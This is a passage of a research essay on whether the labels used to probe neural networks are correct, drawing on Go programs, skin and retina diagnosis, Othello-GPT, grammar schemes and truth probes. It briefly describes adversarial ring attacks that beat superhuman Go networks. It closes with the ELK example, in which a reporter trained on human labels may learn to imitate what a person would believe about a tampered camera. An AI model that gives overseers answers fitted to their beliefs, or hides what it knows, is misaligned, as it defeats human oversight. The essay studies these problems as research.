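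ELF OpenGo, the stronger of the two networks that Tomlin and colleagues probed, has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues' program won 3.5% of its games against ELF without training against it, and people have since used the method to beat ELF. The 30 terms include "alive", "life" and "eye", but the probes for them gave no hint of the problem. In a comment on the blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, which would be fewer than ten of the 9,524 in the study. Misjudging all of them would hardly change the AUC for "alive", so a better vocabulary alone would not have been enough to reveal the weakness.

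Wu thinks each layer passes liberty counts from stone to neighboring stone. The counts add up correctly on a branching group, but on a ring they can keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties several times. In many positions he examined, breaking the ring removed the misjudgment even though the rest of the fight stayed the same. He thought the misjudgment came partly from the networks' convolutional design, in which each layer combines information only from adjacent points. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built a Go program on a transformer, which doesn't have this restriction, and ring attacks beat it too. They suspect self-play is the cause. Training KataGo on examples of the attack didn't solve the problem either, because new versions still worked.

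Once they knew about rings, Wang and colleagues could look for them inside KataGo. They compared its activations on a position with a ring and on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26.

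## Medicine: specialists, non-specialists and disputed diagnoses

A researcher can check a reviewer's comment about a Go group's liberties by having a program count them, but many medical concepts have no such check. For example, no laboratory test can settle whether a mole's border is irregular, even though a biopsy can settle whether the mole is a melanoma. Labels for such concepts are specialists' judgments, and researchers usually check them by asking more specialists.

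### Two vocabularies for skin

For *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), two dermatologists chose 48 terms their profession uses to describe the shape, size, color and texture of skin lesions. One dermatologist with six years' experience then labeled 3,230 photographs from Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection taken from online atlases, and 656 from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses.

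Daneshjou and colleagues found that a linear probe's accuracy stopped improving at around 50 examples, so they used only the 22 of 48 terms that had at least 50 photographs in the larger collection. Specialists had also named the other concepts, but these had too few photographs to test reliably. They included "wheal" (the raised welt of hives) with 21 photographs, "macule" (a small flat spot) with 13, and "blue" and "gray" with 5 each.

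The other much-used vocabulary follows the seven-point checklist for melanoma. *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* (2021) reports that the checklist dates from 1998 and came from a study of 342 lesions. Its criteria include an atypical pigment network, a blue-whitish veil and irregular streaks. A doctor adds up weighted points for the criteria that apply and suspects melanoma once the total reaches 3. *Bulk Production Augmentation Towards Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis* (2021) cites earlier work in which 40 experts using the checklist caught 75.0% of melanomas and correctly identified 76.2% of other lesions as not melanoma.

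For Derm7pt, a dermatologist used the checklist to label 1,011 cases, each with an ordinary photograph and one taken through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier for skin. Some concepts are rare here too. *A Novel Perspective for Multi-modal Multi-label Skin Lesion Classification* (2024) counts 195 cases with a blue-whitish veil but only 71 with irregular blood vessels, of which 23 are in the training set. Derm7pt also covers a narrower range of concepts than SkinCon, because the checklist consists of criteria that point to melanoma. Researchers can't use these labels to test whether a network recognizes the signs of other skin diseases.

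Both datasets are still in use, SkinCon in *DermETAS-SNA LLM* (2025) and Derm7pt in *CFCML* (2026). *CFCML* lists 256 melanomas and 90 harmless moles in its training set, while the 2024 count has 90 melanomas and 256 harmless moles. This is probably a mistake in the description. If the code had also swapped the two names, the overall accuracy would have been the same, as with the bird labels that swap red and blue.

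### How often the dermatologists agreed

Daneshjou and colleagues checked SkinCon's labels in two ways. First, a board-certified dermatologist reviewed 323 photographs and agreed with 97.6% of the labels. The reviewer saw only the terms the original dermatologist had marked, so this check could catch wrongly marked terms but not omissions. Second, two other dermatologists labeled 956 photographs from scratch. Their labels matched the originals 94% of the time overall and 92% on Fitzpatrick 17k.

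These numbers are less impressive than they seem. The first dermatologist marked only about three terms per photograph. The paper doesn't specify whether the 92% covers all 48 yes-or-no answers, but if it does, someone who marked nothing would have matched the first dermatologist on about 93%. Disagreement on 8% of the answers would be nearly four terms per photograph. If the second labelers also marked about three terms per photograph, they shared little more than one with the first dermatologist on average.

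Omissions would hardly lower a probe's measured AUC for rare terms, as the first section explains. They matter more for "erythema" (redness), which the dermatologist marked in about two thirds of the Fitzpatrick photographs.

### What an untrained labeler can see

An untrained labeler can't use "papule" or "pigment network", but for different reasons. A papule is a small raised bump. Most people have seen one, so the labeler lacks only the word and could learn it from a sentence of instruction.

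Exact measurements separate related terms. A plaque is raised, more than 1 cm across and less than 1 cm high, while a nodule is at least 1 cm high. A flat spot is a macule if it is smaller than 1 cm and a patch if larger. Anyone can learn these definitions, but a photograph without a ruler doesn't show the size, and Daneshjou and colleagues acknowledge that judging it is subjective even for a dermatologist. A network gets only the same photograph, and it may represent flat discolored areas without dividing them at 1 cm. If so, separate probes for "macule" and "patch" would both do poorly because the definitions don't match the network's representation.

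A pigment network is a grid of brown lines visible through a dermatoscope. A novice could learn to find the grid, but judging it "atypical" requires experience with many typical ones, which written instructions can't replace.

People seem to need no training to judge the color, symmetry and border of a skin lesion. *ENHANCE (ENriching Health data by ANnotations of Crowd and Experts)* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) collected ratings of these properties from crowd workers and from undergraduates who had never rated such images. The crowd workers saw three examples, then rated asymmetry from 0 to 2 and border irregularity from 0 to 8, and counted how many of six colors were present. Three workers rated each image.

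The two groups' ratings correlated moderately for asymmetry, weakly for color and not at all for the border. The students' freedom to choose their own scales may explain some of the disagreement. Still, "irregular border" is plain English, and people who knew the words evidently applied them differently.

Raumanns and colleagues also had expert ratings for 200 of the images. The experts' asymmetry scores for harmless moles and for melanomas did not overlap, while the crowd's did. Some harmless moles are lopsided and some melanomas are symmetrical, so a perfect separation is surprising. Experts may notice asymmetry that crowd workers miss, but they may also have recognized melanomas and then rated them as asymmetrical. If so, a concept vector trained on their ratings would point partly toward "melanoma". A researcher who found that a diagnostic network relies on "asymmetry" would have learned,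 in part, that it relies on how much a lesion looks like melanoma.

The study also shows why improved diagnosis is weak evidence of good concept labels. Raumanns and colleagues trained networks to predict the crowd's ratings along with the diagnosis, and averaged three such networks. For one type of network, this raised the AUC for the diagnosis from 0.836 to 0.863. When they replaced the ratings with random numbers, the AUC was 0.844. All these differences are about as large as the variation between training runs.

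### Ophthalmologists and retinal specialists

Raumanns and colleagues compared experts with people who had no medical training. Research on diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness, compares people with two levels of medical training. Doctors grade the disease from photographs of the back of the eye as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The grade depends on small signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and hemorrhages.

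In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three general ophthalmologists and three retinal specialists independently graded the same photographs, 1,813 of which were clear enough to use. The specialists then discussed every image they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus, which became the reference standard. The table shows how well each group detected moderate or worse disease. Sensitivity is the share of eyes with disease this severe that a grader identifies, and specificity is the share of other eyes that the grader correctly clears.

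| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Single ophthalmologists | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Single retinal specialists | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% |
| Majority of the retinal specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |

The comparison favors the specialists because the same three people set the standard. Even so, two of them were no more sensitive than the ophthalmologists. Discussion made a larger difference than the extra training. Of the 125 eyes that had mild retinopathy according to the consensus, the ophthalmologists' majority had called 67 healthy, and the specialists' own majority had called 58 healthy.

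A retinal specialist reviewed the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% of the differences, and confusion between a microaneurysm and a hemorrhage for 16%. Another 20% (39 images) came from image artifacts such as dust on the lens, which can look like a microaneurysm. In 33 of those 39 images, the ophthalmologists had graded the eye as more diseased than the consensus did.

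Some of the disagreement was about definitions. The grading scale leaves gray areas, such as how many hemorrhages make a case severe, and the three specialists settled on more precise rules as they talked. They said afterward that they had been more exact than doctors usually are in practice. So besides being more accurate than everyday grading, their consensus puts some of the lines between grades in slightly different places. Another panel might have put them elsewhere, and Krause and colleagues suggest comparing panels.

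The choice of labels also affected what Krause and colleagues could learn about their network. In a photograph 299 pixels wide, a microaneurysm may cover one pixel or less, while at 779 pixels it covers about seven. As they raised the resolution, the network's AUC for detecting any retinopathy rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when they scored it against the consensus, but by less than 0.01 when they scored it against the specialists' majority vote.

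Random errors in the vote can't explain this. Compared with the consensus, the vote was wrong on 3.4% of its positives and 5.2% of its negatives in the 1,813 images. Errors at those rates would shrink a gain of 0.032 only to about 0.029, by the formula from the first section. If the images in the resolution test had similar error rates, the specialists must have tended to miss the same faint spots that the sharper network had begun to find, and the scoring counted those detections as mistakes. A probe for "microaneurysm" would have the same problem if a researcher scored it against labels from doctors working alone.

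### Fifteen crowd workers and one medical student

In Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2017), *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, crowd workers did at least as well as people with medical training at deciding whether a sentence from a medical abstract says that one thing causes or treats another. For each of 975 sentences, 15 crowd workers chose from a list of 12 relations, plus "other" and "none". One expert per sentence judged whether a suggested relation was present. The experts were third-year medical students who had just taken a licensing exam.

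The method, called CrowdTruth, keeps the workers' disagreements instead of taking a majority vote. To score a relation in a sentence, it divides the votes for that relation by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts for all options. In one sentence, workers gave 10 votes to "cause", 2 to "symptom" and 1 each to three other relations, so "cause" scored 10/√107, or about 0.97. A relation counts as present if its score is above a chosen threshold.

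The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 when both are perfect. The first two rows give scores for the labels, and the other rows give scores for a program that learned from those labels.

| | "Cause" | "Treat" |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the crowd | 0.907 | 0.966 |
| Labels from the medical students | 0.844 | 0.912 |
| Program trained on the crowd's labels | 0.642 | 0.854 |
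| Program trained on the students' labels | 0.638 | 0.832 |
| Program trained on one crowd worker's labels | 0.483 | 0.811 |

For the labels themselves, only the difference on "treat" was statistically significant. The scoring also helped the crowd somewhat. Dumitrache and colleagues report the crowd's result at the threshold that gave the best score on these same sentences. They accepted a label as correct whenever the crowd and the student agreed, so errors that both made didn't count. When the two disagreed, the researchers decided the label themselves and dropped the sentences they couldn't settle.

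The two groups made different kinds of mistakes. Crowd workers sometimes noticed that a sentence was about treatment but missed that it didn't connect the two terms in question. The students tended to mark relations they knew to be true even when the sentence didn't state them. For example, hemophilia causes a certain joint disease, and the student marked that relation in a sentence that says only that somebody first described "the relation between" the two. A later paper on the method, *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), lists a similar case, in which an expert marked "treat" for a title that only compares two drugs in a lung condition.

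The question may have encouraged this, because the students saw a suggested relation and only had to confirm or reject it. But something similar may have happened with asymmetry and melanoma. People with medical knowledge can label what they know to be true instead of what the example shows. Such errors can turn a concept vector in the wrong direction, just as a novice's consistent misses can.

The CrowdTruth result doesn't contradict the one on retinopathy, because the two studies required different skills. A careful reader can often follow the relation in a sentence without knowing the disease, because it is stated in ordinary grammar. Grading retinopathy requires noticing a faint red dot and telling it from dust, and care alone can't replace that skill. The studies also compared different people. Krause and colleagues tested no untrained graders, and Dumitrache and colleagues tested no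 practicing doctors.

In both studies, several labelers did better than one, and the CrowdTruth scores stabilized only at about 10 workers per sentence. A panel of 15 medical students might well have done better than the crowd, except where they all knew the same fact.

### A specialist's concepts inside a network

Kim and colleagues looked inside a network, which none of these comparisons did. They applied TCAV to a network that grades retinopathy from level 0 (none) to level 4 (proliferative), and discussed the results with one doctor. For level 4, the results fit clinical practice. The network was sensitive to relevant signs, which *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) lists as laser scars from earlier treatment, certain kinds of bleeding, and the growth of new vessels and scar tissue. The network was not very sensitive to a sign that doctors don't use for that level.

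For level 1, the results differed from clinical practice. Doctors associate this level with microaneurysms alone, and the network was sensitive to them. But its level 1 score also rose with a concept more typical of level 2, which Kim and colleagues call HMA (probably short for hemorrhages and microaneurysms). Because the network often mistook level 1 for level 2, they treated this result as a clue to an error in the network. The doctor said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight for level 1.

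The concept vector may be part of the problem, though. Eyes with hemorrhages usually have microaneurysms too, so a vector trained on whole photographs of such eyes would point partly toward microaneurysms. A step along it would then raise the level 1 score for a medically sound reason. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) tried to separate such concepts by also building vectors from images that hide everything around the relevant finding. This still requires labelers who can tell the two signs apart, and the ophthalmologists in the study by Krause and colleagues often could not.

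The network's overgrading of mild cases is also weaker support than it seems. Kim and colleagues cite Krause and colleagues for their network, and the network Krause and colleagues describe graded 74 of the 125 mild eyes as moderate. Krause and colleagues attribute this overgrading to the cut-offs, which they set so that the network would miss few cases. TCAV analyzes the network's scores before anyone applies a cut-off. If Kim and colleagues used the same network, its overgrading and its sensitivity to HMA may have had separate causes.

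### Labels from language and image-text models

Specialists' time is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to do without it. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), the language model GPT-3 lists the most important features for recognizing each class, and these become the concept vocabulary. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, replaces the human labeler. Training adjusts each unit of the bottleneck so that its activation rises and falls with CLIP's score for one concept.

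On the CUB bird photographs, this produced 211 concepts and a species accuracy of 74.3%, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary network. An earlier kind of bottleneck model that used the dataset's own concepts reached 59.6%. But as the bird example showed, high task accuracy doesn't guarantee that the concepts match their names.

Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying on the method in medicine. They expect it to work best where CLIP works well, and think it may work poorly on small datasets that require specialized knowledge. If a medical dataset already has concept labels, they recommend a method that uses them. They also say an automatically generated list may omit important concepts for lack of domain knowledge, so they suggest working with a human expert.

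Their filters could cause this without anyone noticing. The method drops any concept that CLIP doesn't match strongly to at least one training image, so if CLIP can't recognize a pigment network, the term may be dropped. The method also drops names longer than 30 characters. This keeps explanations of everyday photographs short, but it would remove "intraretinal microvascular abnormalities", a sign doctors use to grade retinopathy.

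GPT-3 and CLIP are old models, and a current model would have a much larger medical vocabulary. Someone would still have to check its labels against labels it did not produce.

SkinCon would be a good dataset for such a test because a second set of dermatologists independently labeled 956 photographs with the same 48 terms. A researcher with access to both sets of labels could train two concept vectors for each common term, one from each set, using the same network and photographs. The distance between the two vectors would show how much specialists differ, a baseline that the comparison of scene labels lacked. The researcher could then add vectors from novices who had read the definitions, and from a current image-text model, and check whether they differ from a dermatologist's vectors more than another dermatologist's do.

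### Blind spots that specialists share

Comparing specialists with one another can't reveal what all of them miss. Dermatologists learn from similar textbooks, and the pictures available to them and to researchers have shown mostly light skin. Daneshjou and colleagues report that Derm7pt has no images of dark skin. They chose SkinCon's sources partly for their range of skin tones, but only about 13% of the Fitzpatrick 17k photographs they sampled show the two darkest of the six skin types on the standard scale.

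They used SkinCon's 22 common terms to turn an existing skin cancer classifier into a concept bottleneck model. On the DDI photographs, the AUC rose from 0.632 to 0.727 for medium skin tones, but only from 0.528 to 0.542 for the darkest skin, where guessing would give 0.5.

The classifier may detect few useful features on dark skin, or the concept vectors may fit light skin better. For example, erythema looks pink or red on light skin but can look purple or brown on dark skin, so a vector trained mostly on light skin may partly represent the color pink. Testing the probes separately for each skin tone would help only if the labels are equally good for every tone. If dermatologists also overlook erythema on dark skin, a probe that misses the same cases would score well.

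Specialist knowledge did help in interpreting the results. The bottleneck model counted "scar" as evidence that a lesion is harmless, a weight that a layperson would have had no reason to question. Daneshjou and colleagues point out that skin cancer can return beside the scar from an earlier operation, and that the dataset probably contained few such cases.

Medical training also creates blind spots by teaching people to ignore what is medically irrelevant. Raumanns and colleagues cite two studies in which scale bars and surgeons' ink marks in skin images impaired a network's diagnoses. All of SkinCon's 48 terms describe skin, so a probing study that used only this vocabulary would not test for either. Similarly, Daneshjou and colleagues mention that classifiers more often miss a collapsed lung on chest X-rays that show no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A radiologist's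 labels for collapsed lung can be correct on every image without revealing that the network is partly detecting the tube.

Labelers without medical training can find these concepts because they haven't learned what to disregard. For example, someone who had never heard of a papule would probably mention the ruler if asked to list everything in the photograph.

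## Othello and grammar: correct labels in different terms

A short program can work out from the list of moves which squares of an Othello board hold black discs. The labels therefore contain no errors or omissions, whereas dermatologists can disagree about whether a mole's border is irregular. A probe trained on the Othello labels can still fail if the network represents the same facts in different terms.

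### Black and white, or mine and yours

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same color, and every trapped disc flips to the mover's color. A single move can therefore flip discs on the far side of the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model learned to predict a legal next move from only the names of the squares already played, such as "D3, E3", without being given the rules or a description of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

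To test whether the network computes the state of the board as an intermediate step, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, while probes with one hidden layer did very well. They concluded that the network represents the board in a form that is "nonlinear in an essential way".

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the lowest error rate each paper reports for any layer.

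| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

The linear color probes were even worse than their error rates suggest. About 53% of the squares are empty, and these are easy to recognize because a square stays filled once somebody has played there. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of each disc at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, which lies between the two papers' figures. The linear probes had apparently learned almost nothing about color, which also explains why they did nearly as well on an untrained copy of the network, with an error rate of 26.7%.

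In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a baseline that doesn't use the network. Classifiers given which player had placed each disc, but no information about flips, got 80% of the squares right. The linear color probe got 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the baseline got 81% and the linear probe got 99%.

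### Why alternating turns defeat a linear probe for color

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, but a linear probe can't. Suppose two activations matter for a certain square. One is 1 if the disc there belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The other is 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's.

| About to move | Disc | Owner | Activations |
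|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | mine | (1, 1) |
| Black | white | yours | (−1, 1) |
| White | black | yours | (−1, −1) |
| White | white | mine | (1, −1) |

The weights (1, 0) separate "mine" from "yours" perfectly. For color, the two black cases average (0, 0), and so do the two white cases. Subtracting one average from the other, as in the first section, therefore gives no direction.

With any weights, a linear probe gives (1, 1) and (−1, −1) opposite scores, so both black cases can be above the cut-off only if the cut-off is below zero. The two white cases also have opposite scores, so both can be below the cut-off only if it is above zero. A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four cases right, and its AUC is always 0.5.

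Multiplying the two activations gives 1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one, and a probe with a hidden layer can learn to do this multiplication. In his blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda speculates that the nonlinear probe did something equivalent. He also found that a linear color probe trained only on odd-numbered moves is nearly perfect on those moves, and works reasonably well on even-numbered moves if its answers are reversed.

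The better labels came from studying the network's neurons, not from greater skill at Othello. Nanda noticed that some neurons were active on every other move. One of them seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the same pattern with the colors swapped on even moves. A general view about networks also supported the new labels. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing something on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both papers, had expected a truly nonlinear representation.

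### What the nonlinear probe and the interventions showed

The nonlinear probe did reveal something about the network, because training must have brought the activations much closer to the answer. On the untrained copy, the same kind of probe got at least 25% of the squares wrong, so it could not have worked out the whole board from scrambled information about the moves. But the probe probably did the last step of the calculation itself, which can't be seen from its low error. A more powerful probe could do more of the steps, much as the probes with a hidden layer in the first section could memorize random tags. The result also depends on how researchers build the probe. Garg's nonlinear probes closed only 45% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

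Interventions also did not show which terms were right. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their nonlinear probe classified one disc as a different color, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors across 1,000 test positions, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. Nanda and colleagues achieved an average of 0.10 just by adding the vector for "mine" or "yours".

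The two methods work about equally well because the player to move is fixed in any single position, so changing a disc's color also changes its owner. An intervention can therefore show that the network uses the information without showing that the labels describe it in the right terms. The simpler method was better at erasing a disc, with 0.02 errors against 0.11.

Later work supports the new labels. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that linear probes in one layer were 99.4% accurate. When the researchers removed those probes' directions from the activations and trained new probes, accuracy fell to 33%, so that layer seems to contain no second linear copy of the information. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they learned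 similar features of the board.

The new labels still leave things out. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs the latest move has flipped. This surprised them, since a network of this type can't update the board one move at a time. They also found that from about the middle of the game, the network often gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it may have a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that using a separate probe for each square ignores that squares and colors are distinct concepts.

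The probes also become less accurate toward the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues suggest that predicting moves may not require the full board by then, or that the board may be too hard for the network to compute. The labels may also contribute to the drop. The paper describes labeling black discs "mine" on odd moves and white discs "mine" on even ones. But an Othello player with no legal move has to pass, and after a pass black plays the even moves and white the odd ones. If the code follows that description, a single pass would swap "mine" and "yours" in the labels until the next pass.

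### Four schemes for who did what to whom

In grammar, researchers have to choose among schemes that linguists designed for different purposes. Semantic roles, for example, describe how each participant takes part in an event, and three schemes give Mary different but correct roles in "Mary bought a book". PropBank gives her the numbered role Arg0, which roughly marks the participant most like an agent. VerbNet labels her "Agent", one of about 30 roles that apply to many verbs. FrameNet labels her "Buyer", a role defined for a particular kind of event.

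Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, probed an early language model, multilingual BERT, with all three schemes. Within each language, they used the same sentences for every scheme, so only the labels changed, unlike in the comparison of scene datasets.

| Scheme | English roles | English accuracy | German roles | German accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 96% | 10 | 71% |
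| VerbNet | 23 | 94% | 29 | 73% |
| FrameNet | 189 | 92% | 300 | 59% |

The accuracies are weak evidence of which scheme fits BERT best, because choosing among 189 roles is harder than choosing among 5. The German data had only about 5,500 labeled participants, fewer than 20 per FrameNet role, which may explain the low score.

The choice of scheme also affected which layers the probes relied on. Each probe learned separate layer weights for the verb and the participant. For the participant, the probes for all three schemes mostly used the layers that also helped a probe for grammatical relations such as subject and object. For the English verb, the PropBank probe used those layers too, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied more on layers that helped identify the word itself.

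This makes sense given the definitions. A probe can't label Mary "Buyer" without information about which verb she goes with, whereas Arg0 often depends more on her place in the sentence. But a researcher who used only PropBank might conclude that BERT handles semantic roles in its syntactic layers, while one who used only FrameNet might conclude that some of this processing happens in other layers.

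Labels that share a scheme's name can still produce different results. The German PropBank probe behaved like the VerbNet and FrameNet probes, not like the English PropBank probe. Annotators had originally labeled the German texts with FrameNet, and other researchers later converted those labels to PropBank's format. Kuznetsov and Gurevych suggest that the numbered roles stayed consistent within each FrameNet event type, which encouraged reliance on the verb's meaning in the probe.

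### How much training the labelers had

Kuznetsov and Gurevych also probed for proto-roles, which replace a single role with a list of properties. According to *Semantic Proto-Roles* (Reisinger, Rudinger and colleagues, 2015), linguists still have little consensus about what a semantic role is. The roles in a short list have unclear boundaries, and a long list makes it hard to state general rules. Reisinger and colleagues instead wrote questions that ordinary English speakers can answer, such as how likely it is that a participant was sentient or chose to be involved.

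These data can't be used to compare experts with untrained labelers. PropBank's annotators had about three days of training, and *Large-Scale QA-SRL Parsing* (2018) reports that the annotation guides for PropBank and FrameNet run to 89 and 119 pages. The English VerbNet and FrameNet roles in the probing study were mapped from PropBank's annotations, so no new group of experts had labeled the sentences. The proto-role labels came from one person, whose habits would affect every label. *An Argument-Marker Model for Syntax-Agnostic Proto-Role Labeling* identifies this person as a crowd worker selected in a pilot.

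The scores aren't comparable either. The proto-role probes predicted ratings on a five-point scale, with mean squared errors ranging from 0.47 for "sentient" to 1.29 for "exists as a physical object". Kuznetsov and Gurevych conclude that BERT encodes some of these properties. But they don't report how much the ratings vary, and if the variance for physical existence were also 1.29, that probe would be no better than always guessing the average rating.

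### Two trees for one sentence

Linguists often describe a sentence as a tree in which each word except the root attaches to another word, its head. In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", Universal Dependencies (UD) makes "chased" the root, attaches "room" to "chased", and attaches "from" to "room". Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) makes "has" the root, attaches "from" to "chased", and attaches "room" to "from". UD links content words directly, which makes trees more alike across languages. SUD makes function words such as "has" and "from" heads, which brings out differences between languages.

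Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues compared the two schemes on 13 languages in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020), using multilingual BERT and versions of ELMo. They used a structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019. The probe learns a linear transformation of the activations so that the squared distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the tree as closely as possible. "Chased" and "room" should be one step apart under UD and two under SUD. A similar probe estimates how far each word is from the root, and an algorithm then builds the tree.

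On average across the languages, the BERT probes identified the correct head more often with UD than with SUD, by 3 percentage points in layer 7 and by 4 points when they combined all the layers. In Italian and Japanese, UD's advantage exceeded 10 points in some layers. The probes did better with SUD in Basque, and showed no clear difference overall in Finnish, Korean and Turkish.

The SUD labels were converted from the UD ones, so differences in labelers' skill can't explain these results, but the shape of the trees might. The longest path from the root to another word averages 4.2 steps in UD and 5.9 in SUD. The more a language's trees deepened in the conversion, the larger UD's lead tended to be, with a correlation of 0.82. When Kulmizev and colleagues instead trained full parsers, which also adjusted BERT, the two schemes were practically tied, at 89.9% for UD and 89.6% for SUD.

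SUD trees are therefore not harder to learn in general. BERT may organize sentences in a way closer to UD, or structural probes may recover shallow trees more easily. To separate these explanations, a researcher could rearrange the UD trees into equally shallow ones that make no linguistic sense. If the probe recovered those just as well, UD's lead would be weak evidence about how BERT organizes sentences.

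A grammar expert could not have told the researchers in advance which scheme to use. Wisniewski (2025), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syntactic Representations of Dependency Parsing*, notes that UD's conventions may not be the best for parsing a single language. *The UD-NewsCrawl Treebank* (2025), which annotated Tagalog news, reports that English and other Western languages remain UD's default reference point, although several linguistic phenomena don't fit its supposedly universal categories.

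### A difference that UD doesn't record

A newer study found a distinction in language models that UD's distances can't express. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on UD trees for 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They then applied the probes to 1,000 sets of three questions like these:

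- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In UD, the pronoun and the last verb are one step apart in all three questions. If the activations followed UD exactly, the probe's distances would also be equal. Instead, compared with the first question, the distance was larger in the second and smaller in the third. This held in most layers of all 13 models. The differences were modest, roughly 5% to 20% of the distance in the first question.

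The extra "to" might explain the larger distance but not the smaller one, because the pronoun and verb are adjacent in both the first and third questions. Another possible cause is that "he" is the grammatical subject of the tensed verb "ate". To test such explanations, Chen and Chin left the words unchanged and replaced only the main verb's activations, for example replacing those for "expect" with those for "think". In 10 of the 13 models, the distance between the pronoun and the last verb then changed in the predicted direction, whichever way the activations were swapped. In 8 models, the distance between "what" and the pronoun also changed as predicted, in the opposite direction.

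Chen and Chin explain the pattern with phases, units of sentence structure in Noam Chomsky's Minimalist theory. The theory covers which grammatical operations can cross a phase boundary but not distances between activations, so they add the assumption that words within the same completed phase are closer together. They also have to assume that in "think he ate", this effect outweighs the separating effect of another phase boundary. Without a separate measure of the two effects, the account could have fit either a larger or a smaller distance, and Chen and Chin call it only one possible account. The evidence that the models represent a distinction UD leaves out is stronger than the evidence that Chomsky's phases describe it.

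### What to try when a probe fails

When a linear probe fails on accurate labels, as it did for some chess concepts in AlphaZero's later layers, a researcher can split the data to check quickly whether the labels use the wrong terms. In Othello, they could train one linear color probe on Black's turns and another on White's. If both probes do well but their concept vectors point in opposite directions, the color labels are missing something that depends on whose turn it is. The same check could work for other concepts, but only if the researcher thinks of the right way to split the data. Splitting by turn is an obvious choice for a board game, but there are many more ways to split sentences.

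Researchers may also disagree about which terms are natural. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. A linear probe on this neuron could predict the squared distance perfectly but the distance only approximately. Most people would label the distance, although Newton's law of gravitation uses its square.

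## True and false statements: labelers who do not know the answer

A truth probe predicts, from a language model's activations, whether a statement the model is processing is true. People have to label the probe's training statements, because no program can label statements in general as reliably as one can label the squares of an Othello board by replaying the game. On hard questions, where a truth probe would be most useful, the labelers may be wrong or have no idea. If they label only statements they are sure of, the probe may learn to predict what they would believe rather than what is true, because the two coincide on those statements.

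### Two targets that fit the same labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imagined AI that protects a diamond by controlling a building full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI predicts what the camera will show after a given series of actions, and people judge which predicted videos look good. But a video might show a safe diamond only because someone has tampered with the camera. To predict that video, the AI must in some form have worked out that the tampering will happen. Latent knowledge is information like this, which a network has computed but its output doesn't reveal.

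Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter", which answers questions using the AI's internal computations, much as a probe would. People train it on scenes simple enough for them to be sure what happened. Training might produce a direct translator, which converts the AI's own information about the diamond into an answer, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would conclude. Both give the same answers in every training scene. But the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a hacked camera can show exactly what it would show if the diamond were safe, so the human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or the camera has been hacked.

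Christiano and colleagues don't claim to know which reporter would result from training. But they say that if people ever make mistakes in their labels, training will favor the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

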